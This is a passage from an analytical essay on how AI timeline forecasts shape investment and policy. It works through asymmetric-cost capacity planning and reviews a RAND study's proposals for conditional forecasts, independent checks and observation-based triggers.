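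Sometimes a published date changes for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a new committee chairman or a corrected arithmetic error. If such a change moves the date two years earlier and companies bring their plans forward by one year, then b, the shift in plans divided by the shift in the date, is about 0.5. Such changes are rare, but they come closest to an experiment. For AGI there is no comparison group, because every large AI company has read much the same forecasts.

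### Counting the costs of being early and late

A company may have unused capacity only because running short would have been worse, but people often treat it as proof that somebody believed a bad forecast. Suppose a company is deciding how large a data centre to build. Each idle megawatt costs it $1 million, and each megawatt it lacks costs it $3 million in lost business. Demand is equally likely to be 50, 80, 100, 140 or 220 megawatts.

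| Capacity built | Average idle | Average shortage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (the median) | 14 MW | 32 MW | $110 million |
| 140 MW | 38 MW | 16 MW | $86 million |
| 220 MW | 102 MW | None | $102 million |

The company should build 140 megawatts, although it will then have idle capacity in three cases out of five. The general rule is to keep adding capacity as long as the expected saving is greater than the expected waste. If a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, the last megawatt worth building has a 25% chance of being needed, so the company should plan for the 75th percentile of demand. (If the two cost the same, it should plan for the median.)

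A company that builds above the median of its demand forecast has not necessarily misjudged demand, and one half-empty building is very little evidence that it has. A company that really plans for the 75th percentile should still run short about one time in four. If it has built twenty data centres and never run short, either its forecasts were probably too high or it cares more about shortages than it admits. This test works only if the results are fairly independent. The carriers' half-empty networks of 2001 all came from the same boom, so they count as little more than one case.

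A choice that is right for a company may still be wasteful for the country. Much of the $3 million is business that goes to a rival, and if the rival has spare capacity, the customer loses almost nothing. A shortage could then cost society about as much as idle capacity, or less.

The same arithmetic applies to preparing for AGI. If being a year late is three times as bad as being a year early, preparations should be ready by the date that has a 25% chance of being too late. Governments are often urged to plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be so much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that the harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented. Asking how many times worse lateness would be is a useful check on the argument.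 Aiming for a date with only a 5% chance of being too late implies that a year of lateness is 19 times as bad as a year of earliness. That ratio may be right for protection against engineered pandemics, but it seems much too high for retraining office workers.

Whether an inaccurate timeline was worthwhile also depends on its costs. In the first example, the technology arrived after 13 years when the forecast was 10, and would have arrived after 16 if the forecast had been accurate. If each year gained is worth $5 billion to the public, the three years are worth $15 billion. If suppliers who prepared for year ten lost $2 billion a year while they waited, their three-year wait cost $6 billion. The inaccurate forecast produced a net gain of $9 billion, but the suppliers bore the cost and will be slower to believe the next forecast. An industry that wants to repeat this effect would do better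 to call its date a target and share the suppliers' risk.

### RAND's proposals

Sarma and colleagues think feedback from forecasts is sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. Optimistic forecasts attract money and staff and may speed up AI, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make officials complacent. They illustrate useful feedback with Moore's 1996 remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Their recommendations include forecasts that depend on choices, independent checks, and stated triggers for changing a plan.

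In a conditional forecast, a forecaster might estimate that a technology will take 13 years at current spending and 10 if spending doubles. This avoids much of Morgenstern's problem, because the forecaster no longer has to guess how readers will react. Officials can also use the forecast to judge whether they could change the outcome, which they can't do if they are given only a 20% chance of some event.

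But people can easily misread a conditional forecast as a statement about cause and effect. Suppose a company will double its spending if its research goes well and not otherwise. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% if the research goes well and 20% if it goes badly, whatever the company spends. A well-informed forecaster will correctly say "60% if spending doubles, 20% if it doesn't", but a minister may wrongly conclude that subsidies would triple the chance. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the spending would remove this problem. Even then, only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the others.

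The case for independent checks is stronger. Few people outside the original teams have tried to reproduce the main AI timeline models or test how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to do both, build rival models, and look for conditions under which each forecast would fail. They also want independent tests of AI. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score.

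Forecasters at independent institutions can still make the same errors, as the similar errors in forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws suggest. RAND's own study is a slightly awkward example. It recommends that forecasters be independent of AI companies, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, which human researchers directed, checked and revised. Checking may also strengthen the feedback, because people are more likely to act on a forecast that has passed an audit. That is a reason to check the most influential forecasts first.

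A trigger ties action to an observation instead of a date. Sarma and colleagues would match triggers to the policy, so that security measures respond to what AI can do in tests and help for workers responds to actual job losses. But a trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose a government needs 18 months to respond and wants to be ready before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold during those 18 months, so the trigger has to be set at about 88 hours. If they double every seven months, it can be set at about 340 hours. Choosing the trigger therefore requires a forecast of the pace, but an error in that forecast usually does less harm than an error in a date fixed years ahead, because officials can keep updating the forecast.

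The study gives conflicting advice on how binding triggers should be. Its summary calls for explicit and concrete ones, but a later chapter advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable and governments did little. Making forecasts useful for action was already among the top priorities when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts in 2020 what AI forecasters should work on. Purely advisory triggers would be easy to ignore, and DARPA's managers showed how quietly a programme can replace its goals. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to reopen the plan within, say, 60 days of a trigger being reached and publish their reasons for changing it or leaving it alone.
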